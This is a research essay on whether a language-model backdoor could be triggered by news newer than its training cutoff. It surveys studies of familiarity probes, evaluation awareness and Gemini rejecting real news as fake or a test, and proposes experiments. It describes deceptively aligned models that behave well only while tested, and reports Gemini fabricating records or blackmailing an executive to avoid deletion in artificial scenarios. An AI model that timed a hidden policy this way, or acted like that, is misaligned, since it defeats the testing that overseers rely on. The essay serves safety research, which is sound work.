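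Other recent work also found it easier to detect familiarity than to use it to control behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, separated real from invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2 2B, and obscure real ones from common ones almost perfectly. But when they added the direction between the two groups' averages to the model's activations, it invented more answers instead of refusing. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, had more success with the newer Gemma-4-12B. Moving its activations along a familiarity direction raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered refusals on unknown ones from 73% to zero. Because this experiment also steered the model, it doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction when its activations are left unchanged.

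For a backdoor, whether training could make some behaviour depend on this signal matters more than whether a model's existing refusals depend on it. Refusals suggest that training could do this, because developers train models to decline questions they cannot answer, and models learn to do so with moderate reliability.

### One readout, changing weights

Brzezinka also compared models before and after further pretraining on Polish text. He tested them on 1,200 real Polish people and places, graded by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In two models, the rank correlation between a probe's familiarity score and page views rose after the further pretraining, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. New training data thus changes the familiarity information inside a model. But Brzezinka fitted a new probe to each model, so the comparison can't show whether a probe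 fitted before the further pretraining would still work after it.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, came closer to testing that, with a model whose training order they controlled:

1. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up alias, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use anything it had learned in pretraining.
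2. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.
3. They asked about each alias in a form that the training had not used, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations just before the answer.
4. They averaged the activations for each group and drew a direction from the average of the last group to that of the first.
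5. They trained probes to tell two groups apart, using 80% of the aliases, and tested them on the other 20%.

Along this direction, the six averages lay in the exact order of training. Probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on aliases left out of the probes' training, but were less accurate on neighbouring groups. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, or used a model without any fine-tuning, accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. The probes still worked at most positions in the text after the researchers matched the groups on measures of activation size and the model's confidence.

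Krasheninnikov and colleagues projected all six groups onto the same fixed direction at the checkpoint saved after each stage. Groups that the model had not yet trained on lay at one end, and the group it had just trained on lay at the other. Training on the fourth group, for example, moved that group's average from the never-seen end to the most recent end. Only the weights had changed, since the questions and the readout were the same before and after. This result is the most relevant one because an unfamiliarity trigger would need the same behaviour.

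However, the researchers computed the direction from models that had finished all six stages, whereas a trigger would need its readout in place before the new training began. The directions from four independent runs were roughly parallel, which suggests that something like this direction already existed in the pretrained model. The direction also made a serious error on the first group. After the fourth stage, that group's average was indistinguishable from those of groups the model had never seen, so a trigger that used this direction might respond to things the model had learned long ago. A second direction, drawn between seen and never-seen groups, separated these averages. Individual aliases from different groups still overlap considerably, and the accuracy of over 90% is for distinguishing early groups from late ones, both of which the model had seen.

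### What the direction measures

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the direction, so a group's position does not depend only on when the model first saw it. Position also depends on the amount of training, because a group that received fifteen passes instead of five moved further toward the recent end.

They then trained for 30 more epochs (full passes through the data) on all six groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. Accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above chance, and the groups' averages stayed in their original order. If the direction only recorded the latest exposure, these differences would have disappeared, so it remains unclear exactly what it encodes. The decay is less of a problem for a relative trigger than it seems,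 because it blurs the order of things the model has learned and isn't evidence about the boundary between those and things it has never seen.

In a separate two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases held back from that fine-tuning. Training can therefore teach a model to use this information in its answers, although the researchers do not claim that models use it without such training. The model had seen every tested alias in earlier training, so the result does not show that it could report that an alias was never in its training data.

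The models were small and the entities artificial. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and probes reached about 85% in Llama 3.1 8B with a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This work did not include training a model from scratch. In ordinary pretraining, developers usually shuffle their data, so a model may process a report from 2025 before one from 1950. Training order then carries no information about dates. It would follow the dates only if developers later trained the model on newer text.

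### New facts about familiar names

News is mostly about people and places that already appear in a model's training data. A model could recognise a report about a long-serving president as new only if it registered the event as unfamiliar despite the familiar name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something similar by putting every alias in both of two training stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage containing a particular question only about 60% of the time, a weaker result than the one for names, and this signal vanished after mixed training.

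Research on membership inference, which tries to detect whether a given passage was in a model's training data, supports the same conclusion. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, using seen and unseen passages from the same distribution. None did significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These methods mostly use a model's output probabilities, and its activations may contain more information. Results might also differ for larger models, which memorise more. But on present evidence, an unfamiliarity trigger would respond more reliably to a new name, such as a company founded last month, than to a new act by a famous politician.

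### Unfamiliar does not mean newer

Membership inference once looked much more successful because researchers had compared older passages from a model's training data with newer ones outside it. WikiMIA, a popular test set, takes its training passages from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its unseen passages from pages on events after the start of 2023. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that scores were much higher with this kind of time gap than without it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) outperformed the best published method on WikiMIA with a classifier that used only the words in each passage, without querying a model. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), the standard methods separated older Wikipedia passages from post-2023 ones even though the model had trained on neither.

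The same problem affects studies of internal activations. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) examined whether a model's internal states distinguish seen from unseen queries, but it divided the queries by the model's release, so the unseen ones were also newer. A probe could succeed on such data by detecting the vocabulary of a particular year. A backdoor that relied on that vocabulary would have a fixed trigger, because retraining the model would not change which words are typical of 2026.

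Material that a model does not recognise is often older than its training cutoff, as models trained only on historical text show. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its prediction loss on descriptions of historical events, measured in bits per byte, rises around the cutoff, while that of a modern model stays flat. But when asked about events from before 1913, even the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for only 6.2% of them. In such a model, a trigger that responded to everything the model could not recall would also respond to most events from before the cutoff.

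How much unfamiliarity reveals about an item's date depends on how widely people would have written about it:

**odds(newer, given unfamiliar) = odds(newer) × P(unfamiliar, given newer) / P(unfamiliar, given older).**

In Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of new songs activated the unknown latent. If older hit songs activated it 5% of the time, activation would multiply the odds that a would-be hit is new by about 15. If obscure older songs activated it 70% of the time, the odds for an obscure song would barely change. (The 5% and 70% are invented for illustration.) A model could therefore detect newness more accurately by also estimating how famous an item ought to be, but this would be closer to what the inference reading describes.

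### A comparison that would separate novelty from recency

The best existing comparison uses classical Chinese. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on books selected to predate 1840, though some later material remained. Liu tested it on official annals that were compiled between 1914 and 1927 and narrate the years from 1645 to 1911. The annals were not in the training data, and their style is much the same for the years before and after the cutoff. Measured relative to a modern model, entries about events after 1840 were 1.38 times as hard for Liu's model to predict as entries about events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the same ratio was about 1.

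Liu then trained smaller models on different sets of books. Adding later court records to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the improvement began in the 1820s, where the added records begin. Extending the training data therefore moves the boundary of what is familiar to a model, but the boundary is gradual and depends on which sources the data includes. In the main model, surprise was already rising before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of its training data end in 1820. An unfamiliarity trigger in a modern model might likewise start to respond before the actual cutoff if the training data has little coverage of the last few months.

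Liu's test compares a past that the training data covers well with a future that it doesn't cover. To separate novelty from recency, the test would also need a past period missing from the training data, which someone could create by retraining the model without any records of the 1750s, for example. Surprise caused by unfamiliarity should then rise both in the 1750s and after the data ends, while a signal for newness itself should rise only after the data ends.

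The same design would work for a test model trained on modern news. Suppose its data runs to July 2026 but leaves out all coverage of a random selection of events from March:

| Item shown to the model | Unfamiliarity trigger | Trigger that follows the definition exactly |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 event, included in training | off | off |
| March 2026 event, left out of training | on | off |
| September 2026 event | on | on |
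| 1870s village register, first digitised in September 2026 | on | off |

The second and fourth rows are the informative ones. Events left out of the training data match real news most closely, because they can have the same kind of subject, prominence and style, but using them requires control over that data. Newly digitised documents can be used to test any finished model, though their old-fashioned language could affect the result.

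The items should contain no explicit dates, since a stored-date trigger could respond to those. Names should have similar token lengths across the groups, a precaution Brzezinka took with his invented entities. Before running the test, the researcher should train a simple classifier on the words alone. If the classifier can distinguish the left-out March events from the September ones, the model could be using the same clues.

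If a model responds to both kinds of unseen material, a tester can use obscure old facts to look for an unfamiliarity trigger as soon as training ends, without waiting for anything new to happen.

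## What models conclude when they meet news later than their training

On the inference reading, newer information activates a backdoor only if it leads the model to conclude that it is in real use. A model may not draw that conclusion. Users of Google's Gemini 3 have reported cases in which the model classified genuine news as fiction or as part of a test.

### Two rival inferences

News from after a model's training cutoff can be evidence that the model is in real use. The training data contains nothing later than the cutoff, so the model cannot have trained on a genuine report of a later event. Tests often leave out such events too, because many are fixed sets of questions that researchers wrote years ago, but ordinary users mention recent events all the time. A model that had learned this pattern could treat a recent event as a sign that training and testing were over. A deceptively aligned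 model, which behaves well only until it expects no further modification, would look for such a sign.

The rival argument starts from the same definition. Any text in the training data about events after the cutoff was written before they happened, so it must be a forecast, a plan or fiction. A model may have been trained on thousands of texts about the years after its cutoff, none of them a factual report from those years. If it applies that pattern when it is in use, it will classify real news as invented. It might then conclude that it is being tested, because safety tests often contain made-up companies, emails and deadlines.

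Bayes' rule shows what decides between the two. Leave training aside for the moment, and write e for a report that appears to describe events after the cutoff. The odds of real use against a test are then:

**odds(real use, given e) = odds(real use) × P(e, given real use) / P(e, given test).**

Suppose a model starts out thinking that real use and a test are equally likely, and expects reports of events after its training cutoff in 20% of real conversations and 2% of tests. (These figures are invented for illustration.) After reading such a report, it should put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of real use. But if the model assumes that the present date is its cutoff, then later events have not happened yet, so it expects real users to report them only as jokes or stories, perhaps in 0.5% of conversations. The same report now makes a test four times as likely as real use.

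Which conclusion the model draws therefore depends heavily on what it takes the present date to be. Any released model should assume that some unknown amount of time has passed since its cutoff, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model's idea of the present can stay close to the period its training data covers.

### Gemini 3 and the news from 2025

The best-known case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 Pro the day before its release on 18 November 2025. By his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. It pointed to small details in image search results as signs that an AI had generated them. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s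 Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), it kept giving the year as 2024, when its pretraining data ended.

Karpathy later noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date. He also thought he might have received an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released product may have behaved differently.

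In this exchange, the model rejected the news but did not conclude that it was being tested. It accused Karpathy of playing a joke, and a person playing a joke is still a real user. A backdoor triggered by real use could therefore have activated even though the model judged the evidence to be fake.

Users reported similar behaviour with search switched on in early 2026. In February, one user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model gave the right name, but in its displayed reasoning it had first treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality. When the same user asked about a broadcast by the vice president, the model reasoned that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that the question was a test. It took the correct current date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. A tester who states the date to correct a model's outdated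 belief could therefore make it more likely to suspect a test.

Individual users reported these cases, and users tend to post the exchanges they find strange. The reports cannot be used to estimate a rate, because nobody sampled conversations at random or counted the ones in which the model accepted the news. A model's displayed reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. The cases do show that a widely used model could write out the rival inference in response to real news and still give an ordinary answer. A tester who read only the answer would have missed that inference.

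The software around the model also seems to affect what date it assumes. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user found that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, a tool for developers. Another user persuaded Gemini 2.5 that his information came from 2025. The model then concluded that it was still in April 2024 and that he was sending messages from the future.

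There is less evidence about later versions. A forum post titled *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes the same error in Google's coding tool, but the web app gave current links for the same request. The user did not name the model version, so the post doesn't show whether Google's newer models still make this mistake.

### How well models tell tests from real use

News is only one clue a model could use. Work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives some idea of how much models can infer from the others.

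The simplest way to test whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. The researchers then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest.

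These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they would raise the question themselves or act on the answer. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly. They also found that the models relied partly on irrelevant clues. Every model in one comparison rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more typical of real use than real conversations with other assistants, apparently because of its writing style. None of the 20 questions in their pool concerns dates, so the scores don't show how much recent news affects the models' judgments.

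A second method is to look for the distinction in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they took the average difference in activations between the two versions as a direction, then used it to separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. In all six open models, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, although some layers did worse than chance.

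The models rarely mentioned this distinction. A second language model read their responses to MASK questions and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score was also little better than a random direction at predicting which responses would mention a test. A tester therefore cannot conclude that a model has not registered the setting just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues also examined copies of two of the models saved earlier in training and found that the distinction was already present after pretraining, so a backdoor that used it would not have to create it from scratch.

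Some of this apparent recognition may only reflect format, since benchmark questions look unlike everyday messages. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on prompts that paired each format with each setting. One Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to chance. Such a model might classify a multiple-choice question about this morning's news as a test because of its layout, regardless of the news's date.

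Suspicion of tests is much more common in some of the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, though considering this is weaker than believing it. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) describes a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. An investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

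If a suspicious model starts with odds of 19 to 1 that it is being tested, then by Bayes' rule, news ten times as likely in real use as in a test would lower those odds only to 1.9 to 1. A backdoor in this model might therefore stay off through a lot of genuine news.

### What a suspected test does to behaviour

In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind showed that Gemini does not always behave better once it suspects a test, which is the change testers usually worry about. They ran it through three sets of artificial situations. In one, a clinic's patient records had to be complete before an audit, which gave the model an incentive to invent the missing data. In another, the model played a number-guessing game with unreliable hints and could find the answer by opening a file. In the last, the model played a company's AI and could blackmail the executive who was about to delete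 it.

A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini treated the situation as artificial and, if so, what kind of situation it described. Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial as it did overall. But it behaved better when it described a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences.

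The researchers note that they have no direct causal evidence, since they compared runs in which Gemini happened to reason differently. The result still complicates any test that uses recent news. Gemini 3's reasoning sometimes classified real news as a simulation, and the DeepMind team saw more unethical actions in simulations, among other settings. A model with no backdoor might therefore behave worse after reading the news, and a tester could mistake this for a relative trigger.

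Nayan and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the apparent setting can change a model's behaviour, because they gave 35 models the same harmful requests and varied how the prompt described the setting. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but with only 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in a few models, raising compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. The "real" and "graded" framings both made the models more cautious, so a tester can't tell from a model's caution which of the two settings it has inferred.

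According to cheema, Anthropic has published little about the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. The 43% figure measures how often awareness of a test shaped a choice, but not whether that choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

### Signs of training that carry no date

Besides being in a test or in real use, a model could still be in training when it receives genuine news, for example if the developer gives it a search tool during reinforcement learning. The model might then recognize from other signs that it is in training.

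One candidate is dropout, in which developers randomly set some of a network's activations to zero during training but not once the model is in use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model chose correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The models could still answer simple questions about the sentences, and they did not simply pick the disturbed sentence for every question.

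This cue comes from the way developers run the model, so it would be present whatever the text's subject. How much it matters in practice is less certain. The original transformer, the architecture behind these models, used a dropout rate of 0.1 in 2017. At that rate, only two of the eight models located the disturbed sentence better than chance. The experiment also let the models compare disturbed text with undisturbed text, whereas dropout in training usually affects all the text. Many recent developers do not use dropout.

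Fornasiere and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic, which reported that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Anthropic also found that a model's reasoning referred to a grader in most long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning. A model that can recognise training could keep a hidden policy inactive even when it reads news it accepts as genuine.

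Dropout would not help a model recognise a test, because testers normally run a finished model without it, as users do. A backdoor that required both recent news and the absence of dropout would stay off in training, but a tester with recent news could still activate it.

### The same news with opposite effects

Suppose several models share a hidden policy of producing the backdoor behaviour b whenever a model concludes it is in real use. Suppose also that they all read the same genuine report of an event that happened after their training cutoffs.

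| Conclusion about the report | Conclusion about the setting | Hidden policy |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | A user is discussing the news | on |
| Genuine | A tester has pasted in the news | off |
| Invented | A tester has written a scenario | off |
| Invented | A user is joking or writing fiction | on |

N(x, D) is 1 in every row, so a trigger that followed the formal definition would always be active. On the inference reading, the definition specifies only the evidence, and the model's other beliefs determine what it concludes from that evidence. A clean test result on recent news is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester also knows what the model concluded from the news.

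Developers have good reason to fix the error that Karpathy met, because users want a model that accepts today's date. The fix might be to train the model on examples explaining that months have passed since the cutoff. If the model has this hidden policy, those examples could also make it more likely to treat recent news as a sign of real use, and so activate a backdoor that the error had kept off.

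### An experiment to measure the direction

The studies of evaluation awareness described above did not isolate the effect of newer information. An experiment that did so would keep the task and format the same and change only the age of the news. It would not need a model with a backdoor:

1. Write pairs of short news reports on similar subjects. One describes an event from well before the cutoff that the model can recall, and the other an event from after its release. Attach the same everyday request to both, such as shortening the report for a newsletter.
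2. For each report, write an equally plausible one with the same date about an event that never happened.
3. Give the model each report and request. In a separate copy of the conversation, ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, and record the probability that the model gives to "real use". Use several wordings, chosen for that model on other transcripts, because Li and colleagues found that questions which work well for one model can fail with another.
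4. For each pair, calculate

**d = logit P(real use, given the newer report) − logit P(real use, given the older report),**

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the newer report raises the probability of real use from 50% to 80%, d is about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 20%, d is about −1.4. A positive value means that newer information points the model towards real use, and a negative value means that it points towards a test.

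If d is the same for invented reports as for genuine ones, the model is probably responding to late dates or unfamiliar content without judging whether the news is real. Asking about tests may make a model suspicious, but this does not affect d if it shifts the log odds equally for both reports. A model with a hidden policy might also answer dishonestly, so the researcher should calculate the same difference with an internal probe, fitted on prompts whose format does not reveal the setting.

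The Gemini cases suggest varying the experiment by stating the current date in the system prompt, or by delivering the report through a search tool instead of the user's message. Either change could reverse the sign of d. The researcher should look at individual pairs as well as the average, because a report of a flood might make a model more likely to treat the conversation as real use, while a startling political story might make it more likely to treat it as a test, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

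## Whether training can teach a policy that depends on newer information

A model may be able to recognise newer information and draw conclusions from it without having a policy that depends on it. There is good evidence that a network can represent such a policy, partial evidence that examples can teach it, and little evidence that ordinary training would produce it without anyone intending to.

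### A harmless version that models already have

Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals after many models' cutoffs, and a harmless relative trigger would produce roughly the same behaviour. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable world events, found the same pattern. Most of the models refused many more questions about events from 2023 to 2025, the period in which their training data ended. A network can therefore represent some policy that changes its behaviour near the cutoff.

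The refusals do not show which condition the models use. One of the models, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually many questions about events before its reported cutoff, which could be due to poor recall or general caution. The refusals also do not show that the policy would shift to a later cutoff without help from the developer, because a developer can train a new model to refuse questions about events after its new cutoff.

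### The labelling problem in ten headlines

Suppose a researcher has a test model whose training data ends in January 2026. The researcher wants it to add the word "heron" to its summary of any headline newer than its training data, and in July 2026 writes ten examples. (The headlines are invented, but assume that the events are real.)

| | Headline | Date | "Heron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Town votes against new harbour | March 2019 | no |
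| 2 | Late goal decides cup final | May 2021 | no |
| 3 | Earthquake closes mountain railway | August 2022 | no |
| 4 | Drug company recalls heart pills | November 2023 | no |
| 5 | First-time novelist wins top prize | October 2025 | no |
| 6 | City votes against new airport | February 2026 | yes |
| 7 | Penalty save decides cup final | March 2026 | yes |
| 8 | Flood closes coastal railway | April 2026 | yes |
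| 9 | Drug company recalls asthma inhalers | May 2026 | yes |
| 10 | Retired nurse wins poetry prize | June 2026 | yes |

All ten labels are correct when the researcher writes them. But once the model has trained on these examples, its training data runs to June 2026, so headlines 6 to 10 are no longer newer than its cutoff. Under the relative rule, the model should now leave out the word for those headlines, even though it was trained to add it. Using later headlines would not solve the problem, because they would also stop being newer than the cutoff once the model trained on them.

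A model that reproduces all ten labels after training therefore can't be following the relative rule exactly. Training can teach that rule only if the model generalises from its own state at first exposure, when headlines 6 to 10 were still new to it, rather than from the headlines themselves.

Repetition probably makes this harder. On the first pass, headline 8 is unfamiliar and its label is "yes", so the update can strengthen a link between unfamiliarity and the marker word. By the fifth pass, the flood may be familiar but the label is still "yes", so the update favours linking the marker word to the date or to the flood itself. A researcher who wants the model to learn a relative rule should therefore use many headlines once each rather than a few many times.

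At first exposure, at least four rules fit all ten labels: add "heron" if the event is newer than the cutoff, if it happened after January 2026, if it is one of these five events, or if it is unfamiliar. Other kinds of item would help the researcher tell the first, second and fourth rules apart, but a thousand more headlines of the same kind would not. The table shows what each rule predicts once the cutoff has moved to June 2026.

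| Item shown after training | Newer than the cutoff | After January 2026 | One of the five events | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline 8 again | off | on | on | off |
| April 2026 strike, left out of training | off | on | off | on |
| September 2026 election | on | on | off | on |
| Obscure by-election from 1962 | off | off | off | on |
| Invented Moon landing in 2031 | off | on | off | on |
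| September 2026 election, after further training on reports of it | off | on | off | off |

The most obvious test, a real headline from September, rules out only memorisation of the five events. The 1962 by-election helps show whether the model is responding to unfamiliar events or to new ones. Further training on the September election helps show whether the policy depends on a fixed date or on a cutoff that moves as the model is trained on newer data. Headline 8 is less useful than it looks, because the model may have memorised its label as well as learning a more general rule.

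If a stored-date trigger's threshold had moved to June 2026 and later to September, the trigger would match the relative rule in every row except the invented Moon landing. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with all explicit dates removed.

### What unfamiliar examples teach a model

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that a model can generalise from what was unfamiliar at first exposure. The researchers measured how well Llama 2 7B already knew the answers to a set of trivia questions by sampling 12 answers to each and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first learned the correct answer to every question. The second learned to answer familiar questions correctly and unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The third was trained on just as many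 "I don't know" labels, but these did not depend on whether the question was unfamiliar.

On questions held back from training, the second copy answered "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. The third copy gave that answer at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. The two copies therefore behaved differently because of how the "I don't know" labels were linked to unfamiliarity, not because of how many there were.

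Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. The model has little stored knowledge that would help it fit each unfamiliar example separately, so it can reduce its training loss by learning a single response that suits them all:

**P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples,**

where sᵢ is the label or reward for example i and L is the training loss. If every unfamiliar example has the marker word, the best blind guess is to produce the marker.

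Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one version, the model received 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, so declining is better whenever p is below 0.6. The model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" also scored −3, it learned to guess.

These results suggest that a model can be taught an unfamiliarity trigger, but they don't fully solve the labelling problem. Training on a trivia question labelled "I don't know" need not make the fact familiar, because the example doesn't include the answer. A news headline contains the news itself, so training on it could make that news familiar. The trivia training also didn't require the model to distinguish new facts from obscure old ones.

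### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would use real news to teach a test model the policy, find out which rule the model had learned, and then train it on some of that news to see whether the trigger changed.

1. Choose an open model whose training data ended at least a year ago. Divide the events since then into three successive periods: one for teaching, one for a second round of training, and a later one that the model never trains on.
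2. Use a harmless marker, such as "heron". There is a precedent in Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this model partly because harmful triggers can make a model behave worse even when the trigger is absent.
3. Match old and new headlines for topic, length and style, and remove their dates. Add the marker to the new ones and train on each headline once.
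4. Train two comparison models. For one, assign the same number of markers at random. For the other, leave the dates in and teach a rule that depends on a fixed date.
5. Test all three models on real events from the second and third periods, obscure old facts, invented futures, and topics absent from the teaching examples. Also add false dates to some items, late ones to old events and early ones to new events.
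6. In the second round, train the models on ordinary articles about half of the events from the second period. Leave out the marker and the summarising task, and keep the other half of the events out of training.
7. Repeat the test, using the same items on checkpoints from before and after the second round.

The sixth step must use ordinary articles. If the researcher showed the model summaries of these events without the marker, the marker might disappear simply because the model had learned to omit it for those events.

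Training on anything can also weaken the marker in general. Write m₁ for the share of items that produce it before the second round and m₂ for the share afterwards. The researcher can then calculate

**shift = [m₁(covered) − m₂(covered)] − [m₁(later) − m₂(later)],**

where "covered" means events in the second-round articles and "later" means events from the third period. If the marker rate falls from 90% to 15% on covered events and from 90% to 80% on later ones, the shift is 65 percentage points. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If both rates fall to 15%, the shift is zero, and the model has largely lost the behaviour.

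The events left out of the second round help identify the rule the model is following. If the model still produces the marker for these events but not for the covered ones, it is probably responding to unfamiliarity. If it stops producing the marker for both groups but still produces it for later events, the threshold has moved with the cutoff.

A second version of the experiment could include some obscure old facts and invented futures, without the marker, in the teaching examples and keep others for the test. This would show whether examples can steer the model away from simpler rules, while the first version shows which rule it learns by default.

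### The nearest published results

No published experiment appears to implement the whole design. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the teaching stage. The researchers trained models with backdoors that activated on news headlines from after their training cutoffs. Changing the models' internal representation of the date changed how often the backdoors activated, which suggests that the learned rule depended at least partly on dates. The main results do not include a second round of training on those headlines as ordinary data, so it remains unknown whether the trigger would have moved to newer headlines.

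Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) controlled for dates more directly in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* by inventing elections, disasters and tournaments for 2030 to 2035. They trained three open models on 542 facts about these events, using synthetic news articles and pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs trained the models to answer questions about the invented events, and others trained them to decline questions about things they had not learned.

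After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 74% of questions about the inserted events correctly. It declined 83% of the 258 questions it should have declined, compared with 81% before training. Some of these questions concerned other invented events from 2030 to 2035, so a rule based only on the year would have trouble producing both results. The rest asked about later events or about details missing from the training data, and Zheng and colleagues give one score for the whole set. Among the other two models, correct refusals fell from 77% to 66% in OLMo 3 and rose from 67% to 75% in Gemma 3.

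This shows that training can make a model treat some future events as known while still declining questions about others. However, the researchers taught both responses directly, and all the events were invented. The experiment can't show whether the model would change its behaviour after reading ordinary news, or whether it can distinguish a new event from an obscure old one.

The second round could make a model stop declining questions it should decline. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on new facts, then asked questions the models should still have declined. Both original models could decline such questions, but after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no appropriate refusals from either. The result was the same for two sets of invented facts and a set of real news from January to June 2025.

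In one example, the researchers asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original Llama model declined to answer, but after fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied that a 14-year-old boy had died. If the marker in the proposed experiment behaved like these refusals, it would disappear even for news the model had never seen. A researcher who tested only the covered events could mistake this for a trigger that had moved.

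Shen and colleagues largely prevented the loss. They froze most of the weights, chosen at random (80% in the best setting they tested). They also replaced the subject of each training example with an invented name and penalised the model for responding differently from the original model. Both models then learned the new facts almost perfectly and still declined at least 95% of the unanswerable questions. Training can therefore move a boundary between learned and unlearned facts, but ordinary fine-tuning may erase it.

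### Green, grue and good behaviour

Even if examples can teach a relative trigger, one might not emerge when nobody tries to teach it. Good behaviour on past data can't settle whether it would, for a reason the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains Goodman's argument with emeralds. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

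For a language model, the equivalent of "green" is a policy of always behaving well, and the equivalent of "grue" is a policy of behaving well only on what it has seen. If the two policies produce the same outputs on all the data D, then D is equally likely under both:

**odds(always, given D) = odds(always) × P(D, given always) / P(D, given only on seen) = odds(always) × 1.**

More data of the same kind doesn't change the odds. Any reason to expect the "always" policy must come from training's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rules it tends to produce.

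### Why training might prefer the simpler policy

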